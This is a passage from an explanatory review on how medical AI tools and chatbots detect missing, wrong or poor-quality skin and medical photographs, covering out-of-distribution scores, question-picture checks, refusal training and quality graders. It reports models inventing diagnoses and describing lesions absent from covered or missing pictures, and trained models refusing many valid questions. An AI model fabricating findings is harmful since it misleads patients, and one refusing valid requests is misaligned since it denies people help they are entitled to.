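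A mismatch is easier to detect when the patient also describes the problem. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) paired the histories of 203 orthopaedic patients with scans of a different body part and asked models for a diagnosis. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pointed out 35% of the mismatches, while GPT-4o pointed out 8.8%. In one type of failure, a model described a torn knee ligament in a shoulder scan.

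Both models are well out of date, and recognising a joint on a scan is different from recognising an elbow in a phone photograph. The result is still relevant to people who write a long description before they upload a picture, because a model may give the answer the text suggests even when the picture contradicts it.

### A photograph with the lesion covered

It's much harder to tell whether a model used a picture when the picture is the right one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the reply alone can't show this, so it compares each reply with the one the model gives without the picture. Another approach is to hide the relevant part of the picture.

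Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, covered the main lesion in 200 skin pictures and gave them to MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. The model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases and abstained in the rest. Its diagnosis was usually basal cell carcinoma, which it also named too often on ordinary pictures. For an uncovered picture of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it diagnosed basal cell carcinoma and, in its explanation, described a "pearly or waxy" lesion that was not there.

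The researchers then changed the prompt to make the model describe the visible features before giving a diagnosis, a method they call describe-then-decide. The model abstained on 72% of the covered pictures, up from 12%. The change also improved diagnosis on normal pictures. On one collection of smartphone photographs, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%, although MedGemma's training data had included that collection.

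One possible reason is that writing a description makes the model use the picture more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next piece of text. The picture received 2.9% of the attention when the model answered a direct question and 4.0% when it described the picture before deciding. A small share can still carry the information that matters, so 2.9% does not prove that the model ignored the picture. The figures are also averages over the whole reply, so the increase could have come mostly from the description, without any change when the model named the disease.

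Describe-then-decide requires no retraining, and a user can ask for it in one sentence. But MedGemma still diagnosed 56 of the 200 covered lesions when using it, and results from a small model may not apply to the large ones behind popular chatbots. The method may also fail when there is no photograph, because the prompt that led Gemini 3 Pro to invent melanomas had asked it to describe the picture and then give a diagnosis.

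Users can compare the chatbot's description with their own skin. If the woman with a flat brown mole on her calf reads about a red, scaly plaque, she has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But a description of a dark mole with a slightly uneven border could easily seem to fit, even if the chatbot never received her photograph.

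## How can a tool recognise a photograph it should not read?

Simple software can catch nearly every missing file or black picture, and a good detector can reject most photographs of unrelated objects. It is much harder to recognise a photograph of the wrong mole, or of a skin disease that was absent from the training data. Current methods accept many of these photographs, reject many suitable ones, or both. Most of the evidence comes from dermoscopic pictures, clinic photographs and X-rays, so the error rates for photographs taken at home are uncertain.

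### Missing files and blank pictures

The simplest check is to confirm that a file has arrived and opens as an image. If it doesn't, the app can ask for the photograph again without calling the model. The app should also count the attachments before it reports a number to the model, since several chatbots invented diagnoses in response to prompts that wrongly listed one attachment.

Miah and colleagues suggest replacing a missing picture with an all-black one, so that one test catches both missing and blank pictures. Their test flags a picture if the standard deviation of its brightness is at most 10.78, on a scale from 0 to 255. It also flags a picture if the amount of variation is almost the same in every part, which is typical of random noise. The test caught all 4,751 blank pictures in their collection and wrongly flagged 120 of the 14,253 real ones (less than 1%).

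The blank pictures were easy to catch because they were all completely black. A finger over a phone's lens can leave a reddish glow that is brighter on one side, so such a picture might pass the test. The real pictures that the test wrongly flagged mostly had little contrast, with a median standard deviation of 10.2, compared with 51.1 for the real pictures that passed. A close-up of a faint rash in even light could also have low contrast, so a developer would need to set the threshold using photographs of skin.

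### Identifying the subject

The woman's photograph of her carpet would pass both tests, because the file opens and a carpet has plenty of texture. The tool therefore also has to identify what the picture shows.

One method compares the picture with written descriptions, using an encoder such as CLIP, which was trained to convert matching pictures and captions into similar lists of numbers. Miah and colleagues compare each picture with 16 descriptions of medical images and 13 of everyday scenes, then convert the similarities into probabilities. They classify the picture as medical if the probabilities for the medical descriptions add up to more than 65%, as an everyday scene if those for the everyday descriptions do, and as mixed otherwise.

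A skin app could match the photograph against descriptions such as "a close-up of skin" and "a carpet". It could also include descriptions of body parts and compare the best match with the place the user marked on a body map. But a close-up of a mole often shows too little of the body to tell a calf from a forearm, and developers can't write a description of everything that people might send by mistake.

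Another method needs no such list. It scores each picture by how unfamiliar it is to the classifier and rejects those above a threshold.

### Three scores for unfamiliar pictures

The simplest score is the **maximum softmax probability**, which is the largest of the shares that the classifier assigns to its categories. If the classifier's raw scores for a picture are z₁, z₂ and so on, the formula is:

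maximum softmax probability = max over i of [exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)]

Here exp(z) means *e* to the power of z, and Σⱼ adds up the results for all the categories. A low maximum means no category has a high probability, so the tool rejects the picture. The method fails when a classifier gives an unfamiliar picture as high a maximum as a familiar one, which happens often.

The **energy score** uses the total that the softmax calculation divides by:

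energy = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The logarithm is natural. Familiar pictures tend to produce high raw scores and therefore low energy, so the tool rejects pictures with high energy.

Two pictures can have the same probabilities but different energies. For the woman's mole, the raw scores were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials add up to 11.21, so the energy is about −2.4. Suppose each score for another picture is 5 lower: −3.0, −4.0 and −4.9. The probabilities are still 66%, 24% and 10%, but the exponentials now add up to 0.076, so the energy is about 2.6. The maximum softmax probability is 66% for both pictures, so it can't distinguish them, but an energy test with a threshold of zero would accept the mole and reject the other picture.

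A photograph of a carpet won't necessarily get low raw scores. The penalty for a wrong answer in ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so training doesn't directly teach the classifier to give unfamiliar pictures a higher energy. They often get a higher energy anyway, but a developer has to test for it.

The **Mahalanobis distance** ignores the final scores and uses the features, the numbers with which the network represents the picture. The developer calculates the average features for each category and how much they usually vary. For a new picture with features f, the squared distance to the nearest category is:

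distance² = min over i of [(f − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μᵢ)]

The average for category i is μᵢ, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, makes a deviation count for less if the feature usually varies a lot. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 units from the average adds 25 to the squared distance on the first feature, but only 0.25 on the second.

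### Everyday objects, healthy skin and ink

These scores can give very different results. In *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of mostly everyday pictures, to networks trained on dermoscopic pictures of eight skin conditions. They used AUROC to measure how well each score separated unsuitable pictures from suitable ones. For one network, it was 0.591 with the maximum softmax probability, barely better than chance, and 0.999 with the Mahalanobis distance.

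If the developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of suitable pictures, the softmax method rejects 9% of the everyday photographs and the Mahalanobis method rejects 99.9%. The network's features evidently contain enough information to recognise an irrelevant picture, even though its final probabilities do not.

Healthy skin was harder to recognise. At the same threshold, the Mahalanobis method rejected 82% of 723 photographs of healthy skin from social networks. These came from different cameras, which may have made them easier to spot, but that can't explain the whole result, because the method also rejected 81% of lesion-free crops from the original dermoscopic collection.

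Huang and colleagues' own detector rejected 91% of the healthy-skin photographs. However, it needed examples of the pictures it was meant to reject to select which layer of the network to use, and an app's developer can't collect examples of every kind of unsuitable photograph in advance. Everyday objects may also be harder for a phone app to reject than they were for these networks, because carpets, clothes and furniture appear in the background of many suitable phone photographs but hardly ever in dermoscopic ones.

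Ink on the skin is another difficulty, since a patient may circle the mole before photographing it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on skin pictures without ink, rulers or colour charts, and tested whether 40 detection methods could spot pictures with ink or a chart. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis method was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Most of the other methods also did worse when the mark was a different colour from the lesions.

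Black ink was harder to detect than red, although it looks less like a lesion. The researchers digitally recoloured some of the charts to check that colour was responsible. They think colour changes mostly affect features that already vary a lot among the training pictures. The Mahalanobis distance gives such features little weight, as in the example with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Removing the colour-sensitive features from the calculation reduced the problem for several methods. Unless developers do something similar, a detector that performs well on red marks could miss a circle in black biro.

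### Diseases missing from the training data

A photograph of an unfamiliar disease is harder for a tool to detect than one of a carpet because it shows a real skin lesion, often one that resembles a disease on the tool's list. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), a large Google study of this problem, used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took the photographs with ordinary digital cameras.

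The classifier learned to name the 26 conditions that had at least 100 cases each. The researchers treated the other 199 as rare and divided them into three groups: 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. No rare condition was in more than one group, so every rare condition in the test was new to the classifier.

Training a classifier with examples of rare diseases helps only if what it learns also applies to other rare diseases. The researchers compared several training methods. In *outlier exposure*, training penalises the classifier for giving a confident answer about a rare disease. If there are three categories, the ideal answer gives each a probability of one third. A simpler method adds one extra category for all rare diseases.

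Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 rare training diseases its own category and added up their probabilities to get the probability that a case is rare. They call the method hierarchical outlier detection. During training, the penalty has two parts:

total penalty = −log p(correct condition) + λ × [−log p(correct group)]

The two groups are "common" and "rare", and λ sets how much weight the group gets. The second part rewards the classifier for classifying a disease as rare even if it picks the wrong rare disease.

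Suppose a patient has a disease that was not in the training data. The classifier gives eczema 25%, the other common conditions 15% in total, and 20 rare diseases 3% each. Eczema is the most probable single condition, so a plain classifier would name it. But the rare diseases add up to 60%, which is a good reason for the tool to decline to diagnose.

| Method | Trained on rare diseases | AUROC for detecting new rare diseases | Accuracy on common conditions |
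|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One extra category | Yes | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| A category for each rare disease | Yes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical method, λ = 0.1 | Yes | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Five hierarchical models combined | Yes | 0.830 | 76.3% |

The Mahalanobis distance, which was almost perfect on everyday objects, did worst on unfamiliar diseases. Guha Roy and colleagues think they had too few examples of some conditions to estimate how the features vary. Their network had 512 features, so the covariance matrix alone had 512 × 512 entries. A developer who tested detectors on carpets and cars could therefore choose one that is poor at detecting unfamiliar diseases.

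The weight given to the group, λ, also had to be small. When the researchers raised it to 1, accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%, because training focused too much on separating common conditions from rare ones.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.830 still makes many errors. Many studies also report FPR95, the share of one group that the detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly. The five combined models had an FPR95 of 61.4%. Detection could probably improve with more training examples, as the AUROC of a single hierarchical model rose steadily from 0.731 with 17 rare training diseases to 0.794 with all 68.

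The combined models did better on dangerous diseases, with an AUROC of 0.892 for rare conditions that could cause death or permanent harm if untreated. This is encouraging, but there were only 64 such cases. The researchers also assigned a penalty of 1 to each wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to each common condition the tool declined to name. The total penalty was lowest when the models caught 92% of the rare diseases. That percentage would change with a different estimate of the harm from an unnecessary refusal.

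### Other detectors, before and since

Two other studies from 2021 found similar difficulties with dermoscopic pictures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) left actinic keratosis out of the training data and used it as the unfamiliar disease. They concluded that existing detectors, including the softmax and energy scores, were poorly suited to detecting a new disease among other dermoscopic pictures.

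They also noticed that a single threshold makes the detector reject many uncommon diseases as unfamiliar even though they are on the list, because a classifier is usually less confident about diseases with few training pictures. They therefore trained a separate yes-or-no output for each disease and gave each output its own threshold. If every output is no, the tool treats the disease as unfamiliar. This improved the average accuracy across diseases, although overall accuracy on the full test set was only 65%.

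In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) tested detectors on two kinds of unfamiliar picture. Their best method for spotting ordinary photographs among dermoscopic ones had an AUROC of 0.910, but it scored 0.476 and 0.404 on two unseen skin conditions, which is worse than guessing. The plain softmax score reached 0.809 and 0.732 on the same two conditions.

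Kim and colleagues also compared skin tones. In 13 of 18 comparisons, the detectors were better at flagging unfamiliar pictures of dark skin. The training pictures included very little dark skin, so the detectors may have been reacting partly to the skin tone. If so, they would also reject suitable photographs from people with dark skin, an error that these figures don't measure. The samples of unseen conditions on dark skin were also tiny, at ten and nine pictures.

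Newer methods have made progress but have not solved the problem. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.733 and an FPR95 of 74.5% on Skin40, a collection of skin-disease pictures. We can't compare these numbers directly with Guha Roy and colleagues' 0.830 and 61.4%, because the diseases and pictures differ. But an error rate of 74.5% is too high for a tool that must recognise unfamiliar diseases by itself.

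*MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) aims to reduce confusion between uncommon and unfamiliar diseases. It combines three classifiers, one focused on common diseases, one on uncommon diseases and one balanced between them, with a fourth component that learns only to separate suitable pictures from unsuitable ones. On the dermoscopic pictures from the 2019 ISIC contest, the system reduced the FPR95 by an average of 13% compared with earlier methods. The average covers unfamiliar diseases, corrupted pictures and everyday photographs, so the improvement for unfamiliar diseases alone may differ.

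### Comparing the question with the picture

A chatbot needs a different kind of check, because whether a picture is suitable depends on the question. A photograph of a car engine is fine if the user asks about a car. In June 2026, Miah and colleagues introduced a check called TC-LIA (Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment), which compares the question with the picture before the chatbot's answer reaches the user. It uses CLIP and works as follows:

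1. CLIP's text encoder turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. Its image encoder divides the picture into small patches and processes them through 32 layers. After each layer, TC-LIA converts the numbers for each patch into a vector of the same kind as the question's.
3. TC-LIA calculates the cosine similarity between each patch and the question. This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
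4. For each layer, it averages the ten highest similarities, which gives a series of 32 numbers.
5. It summarises the series with the average over the later half of the layers, the gain (the later average minus the earlier one) and the slope of a straight line through the series.
6. It combines these with the final similarity between the question and the whole picture.

The formula for the combined score is:

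score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × later average + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The idea is that evidence for the question should become clearer in the later layers. On half of the researchers' question collections, the similarity for matching pictures rose from about 0.12 in the early layers to about 0.20 at the end. For unrelated pictures, it stayed between 0.12 and 0.14.

Suppose a matching picture and an unrelated one both have an early average of 0.12. The matching picture has a later average of 0.18 and a final similarity of 0.25, while the unrelated one has a later average of 0.13 and a final similarity of 0.15. Their scores are about 0.18 and 0.11, so a threshold between those two values would separate them.

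TC-LIA does not need to be trained on unsuitable pictures or rely on the chatbot to check its own input. Used alone, TC-LIA correctly sorted 83.5% of inputs as related, unrelated or blank, with a mirage rate of 7.5%.

The 7.5% is a share of all inputs, three quarters of which were invalid. Out of 1,000 inputs, TC-LIA therefore let through 75 of the 750 invalid ones, or 10%.

TC-LIA also rejected many valid pictures. Its accuracy of 83.5% means that it sorted 165 of the 1,000 inputs wrongly. It accepted 75 invalid inputs, which leaves 90 other errors. The blank test caught every black picture and rarely mistook an unrelated picture for a blank one, so nearly all of these 90 must have been valid pictures that TC-LIA called unrelated. Only 250 inputs were valid, so it rejected about a third of them. Most users of a skin app send a suitable photograph, so an app with that error rate would annoy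 far more people than it protected.

Most of TC-LIA's performance seems to come from comparing the question with the whole picture. This comparison, called the final similarity, achieved an accuracy of 82.1% and a mirage rate of 7.7% on its own. When Miah and colleagues measured it with a newer encoder, SigLIP, it separated valid from invalid inputs better than the full TC-LIA score did, with an AUROC of 0.908 against 0.880. A developer might therefore gain more from a better encoder than from following the picture through all 32 layers.

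TC-LIA recognised pictures from another field well, with an average AUROC of about 0.92. On wrong pictures of the right kind, it scored above 0.80 in seven of the ten collections, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 in the other three, which contained chest X-rays and pathology slides. CLIP represents chest X-rays similarly even when they come from different patients. None of the collections consisted of patients' skin photographs, but two moles on the same leg probably present the same difficulty.

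TC-LIA also depends on the wording of the question, because "What is this?" gives it almost nothing to compare with the picture. An app could instead compare the photograph with its own sentence, such as "a close-up of a mole on skin". That would confirm that the photograph shows a mole, but the user could still have photographed the wrong one.

### Teaching a chatbot to decline

A developer who can retrain the model may be able to teach it to reject unsuitable pictures itself. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a method called TIDE, which adds the unsuitable pictures that ordinary training data lack.

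TIDE trains a model in two stages. In the first, the program shows the model a question with the correct picture and four wrong ones, and adjusts the part that passes visual information to the language model until the correct picture matches the question best. In the second, the program pairs each question with four pictures: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one of the same general kind and one from another field. The model learns to answer when the picture is correct and to decline for the other three. The second stage used 3,000 questions, which made 12,000 examples.

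The researchers applied the method to ten models whose weights anyone can download. The share of invalid inputs that the models answered fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table shows the average of four training runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Input | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black picture | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Picture from another field | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
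| Wrong picture of the same kind | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct picture | Declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

After the training, the model still answered about a quarter of the questions that came with a wrong picture of the same kind, and it refused far more questions with valid pictures than before. Its overall accuracy on valid pictures hardly changed, probably because the training also improved some of its other answers.

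The model refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid questions, depending on the training run, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. In general, runs that produced fewer mirages refused more valid questions. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced mirages to 3% but refused 44% of valid questions, and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Developers can adjust the balance after training by making the word that begins a refusal more or less likely. For one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut refusals of valid questions from 29% to 10%, with mirages at 10%.

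Ahmed and colleagues also left out some of the training pictures to see which ones mattered. A model trained on correct and black pictures never answered a question about a black picture, but it answered 92% of questions paired with a wrong picture. It had apparently learned to decline only when the picture was black. Training a model to refuse unanswerable questions in general also helped little, leaving the mirage rate at 77%. A skin tool would therefore need training examples of the mistakes its users make, such as photographs of healthy skin or the wrong body part.

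TIDE may also make a model decline valid pictures of poor quality. A model that had been through the second stage declined 22% of valid pictures when they were sharp and 75% when the researchers blurred them, although its training had not included blurred pictures.

A separate check in front of a model without TIDE training can sometimes prevent as many mirages as the training does. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a check based on SigLIP reduced the mirage rate to 6%, the same as TIDE in that comparison, and refused slightly fewer valid questions. But the TIDE-trained model answered 45% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38% for the model with the check. On most of the other models, TIDE produced fewer mirages than the check for the same number of refusals. A company that builds its app on another firm's closed model may still need a separate check, because it usually can't retrain the model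 this way.

### Asking the chatbot to check its own input

The easiest solution would be to ask the chatbot whether the picture is suitable before asking it for a diagnosis. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar ability with 1,880 tasks. Each task shows a grid of four or nine medical pictures, and the model has to find the one that doesn't belong or answer that they all do. The odd one out might be upside down, show another part of the body or come from a different kind of scanner. In 705 of the tasks, all the pictures belong.

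Khan and colleagues tested 17 models. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2% across five ways of asking the question, compared with 88.4% for human experts.

Many models reported faults in grids that had none. Human experts answered correctly for 95.7% of these grids, compared with 22.7% for GPT-4o, 26.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A model that nearly always reports a fault would catch most unsuitable photographs but also reject most good ones.

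The wording of the question also made a large difference to the score. MedGemma 1.5 scored 86.1% when it had to state the position of the odd picture, but 23.6% when it had to choose the position from a list. A developer who tested only one format could badly misjudge how well the model would work as a checker.

These results are only indirectly relevant to skin apps. The pictures are mostly X-rays, scans and ultrasound images, and finding the odd one out in a grid is different from judging a single photograph. Grids of nine were especially hard. The commercial models tested were also older or smaller, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.0% on the set that tested for the wrong body part or viewpoint, so it might be better at noticing an elbow in place of a foot than its average suggests.

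Newer models did better on the simpler task of labelling a single input before answering. In Miah and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the right label 87.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 81.9%.

Outside checks helped even the strong models. Miah and colleagues trained a small program to combine the chatbot's own label with TC-LIA, the blank test and the comparison with written descriptions. The program reduced the share of invalid inputs accepted from 15% to 8% for Claude and from 24% to 9% for GPT-5.4. The extra checks took about 0.17 seconds per picture.

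But the combined system was much less reliable on a kind of picture missing from its training. When the researchers excluded one collection of chest X-ray questions from training and then tested the system on that collection, it accepted about a third of the invalid inputs. The training included no photographs of patients' skin, so a developer would need to test the system on those before relying on it.

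## How should a tool judge picture quality, and what should it do with a rejected photograph?

Even a photograph of the right mole may be too dark or blurred to read. Software trained on clinicians' ratings can catch many poor pictures, though clinicians often disagree about which ones are too poor. In a small pilot, immediate feedback reduced the number of patients with a poor photograph by just over half. Some patients will still be unable to take an acceptable picture, so a tool needs another way to help them, and it must never let them mistake a rejection for a sign that nothing is wrong.

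### Training a grader on clinicians' ratings

Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues (2022, *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool*) trained and tested TrueImage 2.0, a tool that grades picture quality, on 1,700 photographs that 650 patients had sent to Stanford's dermatology service for remote appointments.

Trainee dermatologists rated each photograph from 0 to 4:

- **0:** perfectly clear.
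- **1:** minor flaws, but the clinician can tell what is happening.
- **2:** the clinician can probably tell, but the quality isn't great.
- **3:** the clinician can barely make out what is happening.
- **4:** the clinician can't tell at all.

The researchers counted photographs rated 2 or more as poor, and 37.6% were. The raters gave a reason for each poor rating: blur, lighting, zoom or cropping, or something else. The scale measures whether a clinician could use the picture, so a blurred background usually doesn't matter.

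TrueImage combines ten programs. Four are neural networks trained first on everyday pictures and then on the ratings. The other six use measurements the researchers chose, such as how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. To measure this, the program adds up the brightness of the four pixels around each pixel and subtracts four times that pixel's own brightness. At a sharp edge where brightness jumps from 50 to 200, the result is 150. If blur spreads the same change evenly over five steps, the largest result is only 30. A picture in which these results vary little is probably blurred.

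The final score is a weighted sum of the ten outputs. The program compares this score with a threshold to rate the picture "good" or "poor", and it gives a reason only if it rejects the picture.

On about 350 test photographs from patients not in the training set, the AUROC was 0.78 for overall quality, 0.84 for blur and 0.70 for lighting. Because the lighting check makes mistakes, some patients will move to a brighter room when lighting wasn't the problem.

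In the pilot, 98 patients at two Stanford clinics photographed their skin problem with an iPhone. If TrueImage rejected the picture, it gave a reason and let them try again, up to four attempts in total. Three dermatologists rated the first photograph poor for 34 patients and the final one poor for about 15, a fall of 56%. The abstract gives 68%, which seems to leave out the 13 patients who never took a picture that TrueImage accepted. On average, patients took 1.7 pictures and spent an extra 30 seconds.

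No comparison group retook photographs without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again. The clinics also had better lighting than most homes, and a coordinator made sure patients understood the interface. But TrueImage's feedback identified only the problem, not how to fix it, so clearer instructions might help more patients.

### Checks on the phone

*Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography* (Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova, 2023) used 36,509 photographs from an app for tracking skin disease, each labelled by up to 12 dermatologists. Its picture-quality grader, ImageQX, caught 71% of the photographs that the dermatologists had labelled poor and wrongly flagged 7% of the others.

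ImageQX was worse at identifying the fault. It detected 60% of blurred pictures but only 31% of badly framed ones. The dermatologists also agreed far more about blur (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about framing (0.24). An app's advice to hold the phone still therefore deserves more confidence than its advice to centre the mole.

A check can also run while the person is taking the picture. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that looks for poor sharpness, blur, bad exposure and compression damage, and asks for another picture if it finds a problem. The researchers trained the check on photographs they had artificially distorted. This makes labelled examples easy to produce, but a slightly distorted picture may still be readable, and a clinician's rating would measure that readability. Medical students took the photographs in a Brazilian hospital, from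 about 5 centimetres away and with on-screen guides. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the check, and the researchers did not test it with patients at home.

SkinVision's app checks lighting, sharpness and contrast before it takes a photograph. In *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (2023), Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues offered it to 50 patients who had contacted a Dutch general practice about a suspicious spot. Of these, 22 managed to use it alone and 24 needed help from a researcher, friend or relative. For the other four, even the researcher couldn't get a result. SkinVision funded the study.

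Some newer studies of patients' photographs don't test a quality check. In the 2026 study *Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartphone-Based Patient-Initiated Store-and-Forward Teledermatology*, researchers gave patients standard instructions and excluded two submissions as inadequate. They did not ask for new pictures or score the quality of the other submissions, so the study can't show whether feedback would have helped.

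### Dark skin, pale lesions and ears

It's unclear whether graders wrongly reject more photographs of dark skin. TrueImage's AUROC was 0.79 for skin types I to III and 0.75 for types IV to VI, a difference that could be due to chance. The darker group had only 63 photographs, too few to rule out a substantial gap, and nobody in the pilot had type VI skin.

AUROC is also the wrong measure of whether a grader rejects more good photographs of dark skin than of light skin. A grader could separate good pictures from poor ones equally well in both groups but give every picture of dark skin a lower score. A single threshold would then reject more good photographs of dark skin. To detect this, developers need to compare how often the grader rejects photographs that clinicians have judged readable, across skin tones. Neither the TrueImage nor the ImageQX study reports such a comparison.

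A skin app that requires a fixed minimum brightness could wrongly reject photographs of darker skin. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, tested the measures in an international standard for identity pictures. The overall quality score and most of the individual measures showed no clear difference by skin tone, but the scores for brightness and for the range between light and dark fell as skin got darker. TrueImage also measures very dark pixels, although its later stages may learn to allow for skin tone.

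There is even less evidence on body sites. SkinVision's app couldn't assess four lesions. Two were on or around the ear and covered by hair. The other two had no pigment, so the software couldn't distinguish them from normal skin. Better lighting or a steadier hand might not have solved either problem.

### The cost of a strict check

Suppose people upload 10,000 photographs, of which 500 are unsuitable. A check that misclassifies 10% of each group accepts 50 unsuitable photographs and rejects 950 suitable ones. About two thirds of its rejections are mistakes, because far more of the photographs are suitable than unsuitable.

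The table compares this check with two other invented settings.

| Setting | Unsuitable accepted | Suitable rejected | Bad pictures let through | Good pictures turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30% | 3% | 150 | 285 |
| Middle | 10% | 10% | 50 | 950 |
| Strict | 2% | 25% | 10 | 2,375 |

The strict setting rejects 40 more bad pictures than the middle one, but it also rejects 1,425 more good ones, or about 36 for each additional bad picture. That might be acceptable if everyone took a new picture within a minute. But even at the middle setting, if one in ten of the 950 people whose good pictures were rejected gave up, 95 people would get no answer.

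The best setting also depends on how many uploads are unsuitable. If 37.6% were unsuitable, as in the Stanford collection, the middle setting would accept 376 bad pictures and reject 624 good ones. *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology* puts the share of low-quality photographs at roughly 10% to 40% when patients take them and 5% to 20% when trained clinicians do, so a threshold chosen in a clinic may be wrong for home use.

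Repeated attempts make the check more likely to accept an unsuitable picture. If each unsuitable picture has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, someone who sends four has a 34% chance of having at least one accepted (1 − 0.9⁴). In practice, attempts by the same person are not independent. A check that rejects a pale lesion once will probably reject it every time, however many good photographs the person takes.

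### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

Strict requirements for picture quality caused problems when Google tested software for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. They found that the software required better pictures than nurses could always take in clinics with limited resources.

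The software had identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy, but its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed no disease.

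Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that slow connections added to the delay, with each image taking 60 to 90 seconds to upload. A home user with a weak signal could face the same wait after every retake.

A later Thai trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, treated an unreadable image as a reason for referral, alongside eye disease and poor eyesight. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% needed a referral for one of these reasons. Retina specialists also reviewed every image. Referring people with unreadable images avoids leaving them unexamined, but it works only if there are enough specialists to see them.

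Unreadable images are common in eye screening. In Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* found that 26.7% of images were unreadable. After the researchers excluded people with certain eye conditions that prevented good pictures, 11.7% of participants still had no readable image of either eye. The study used a dedicated camera, so these percentages don't predict how often a phone photograph of skin would fail.

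### Failures that published accuracy can hide

*Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses* (Loghin, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI for fungal skin and nail infections, 13 of which used photographs or dermoscopic pictures. The 33 studies almost never reported how often the technology failed to produce a usable result.

The exceptions don't cover phone photographs. An independent evaluation of a DNA test found a failure rate of 5.9%, and in a study of nail clippings under the microscope, 30% of the samples were unusable. Loghin and colleagues also point out that developers who run their own tests know the equipment well, so ordinary users may have more failures.

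The way researchers count unreadable images can change the reported accuracy too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy* describes an eye-screening study with a reported sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 100%. When the reviewers recalculated the results without counting unreadable images as positive, both fell to about 86%. A company that advertises its app's accuracy should therefore disclose how many photographs the app rejected and how the company counted them.

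### Retakes, questions and human review

When an app rejects a photograph, it should first give an instruction that the person can follow at once, such as "tap the mole on the screen to focus". "Poor quality, try again" doesn't explain what to change. The app should ask for a new photograph while the person still has the phone in hand, because they may not respond to a later request. In *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma*, staff reviewed patients' photographs and asked for more on 111 occasions. Patients sent new pictures on 48 occasions and didn't on 61.

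A tool should limit retakes, because some people won't manage a good enough picture however clear the advice is. *Enhanced Dermatology Image Quality Assessment via Cross-Domain Training* (2025) notes that patients may take poor pictures even after proper training. TrueImage stopped after four attempts and selected the best picture. That is reasonable if a clinician will look at the picture next, but if the app passes it to a diagnostic classifier, the limit lets the classifier receive a picture that failed the quality check.

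The app can ask about urgent symptoms before the first photograph, so that someone with a bleeding or rapidly changing spot doesn't have to go through several retakes before being told to seek care. Of the 50 patients in the SkinVision study, 17 had noticed a change in the lesion's size, shape or colour, and five reported bleeding. An app could use this information even if the photograph failed the quality check.

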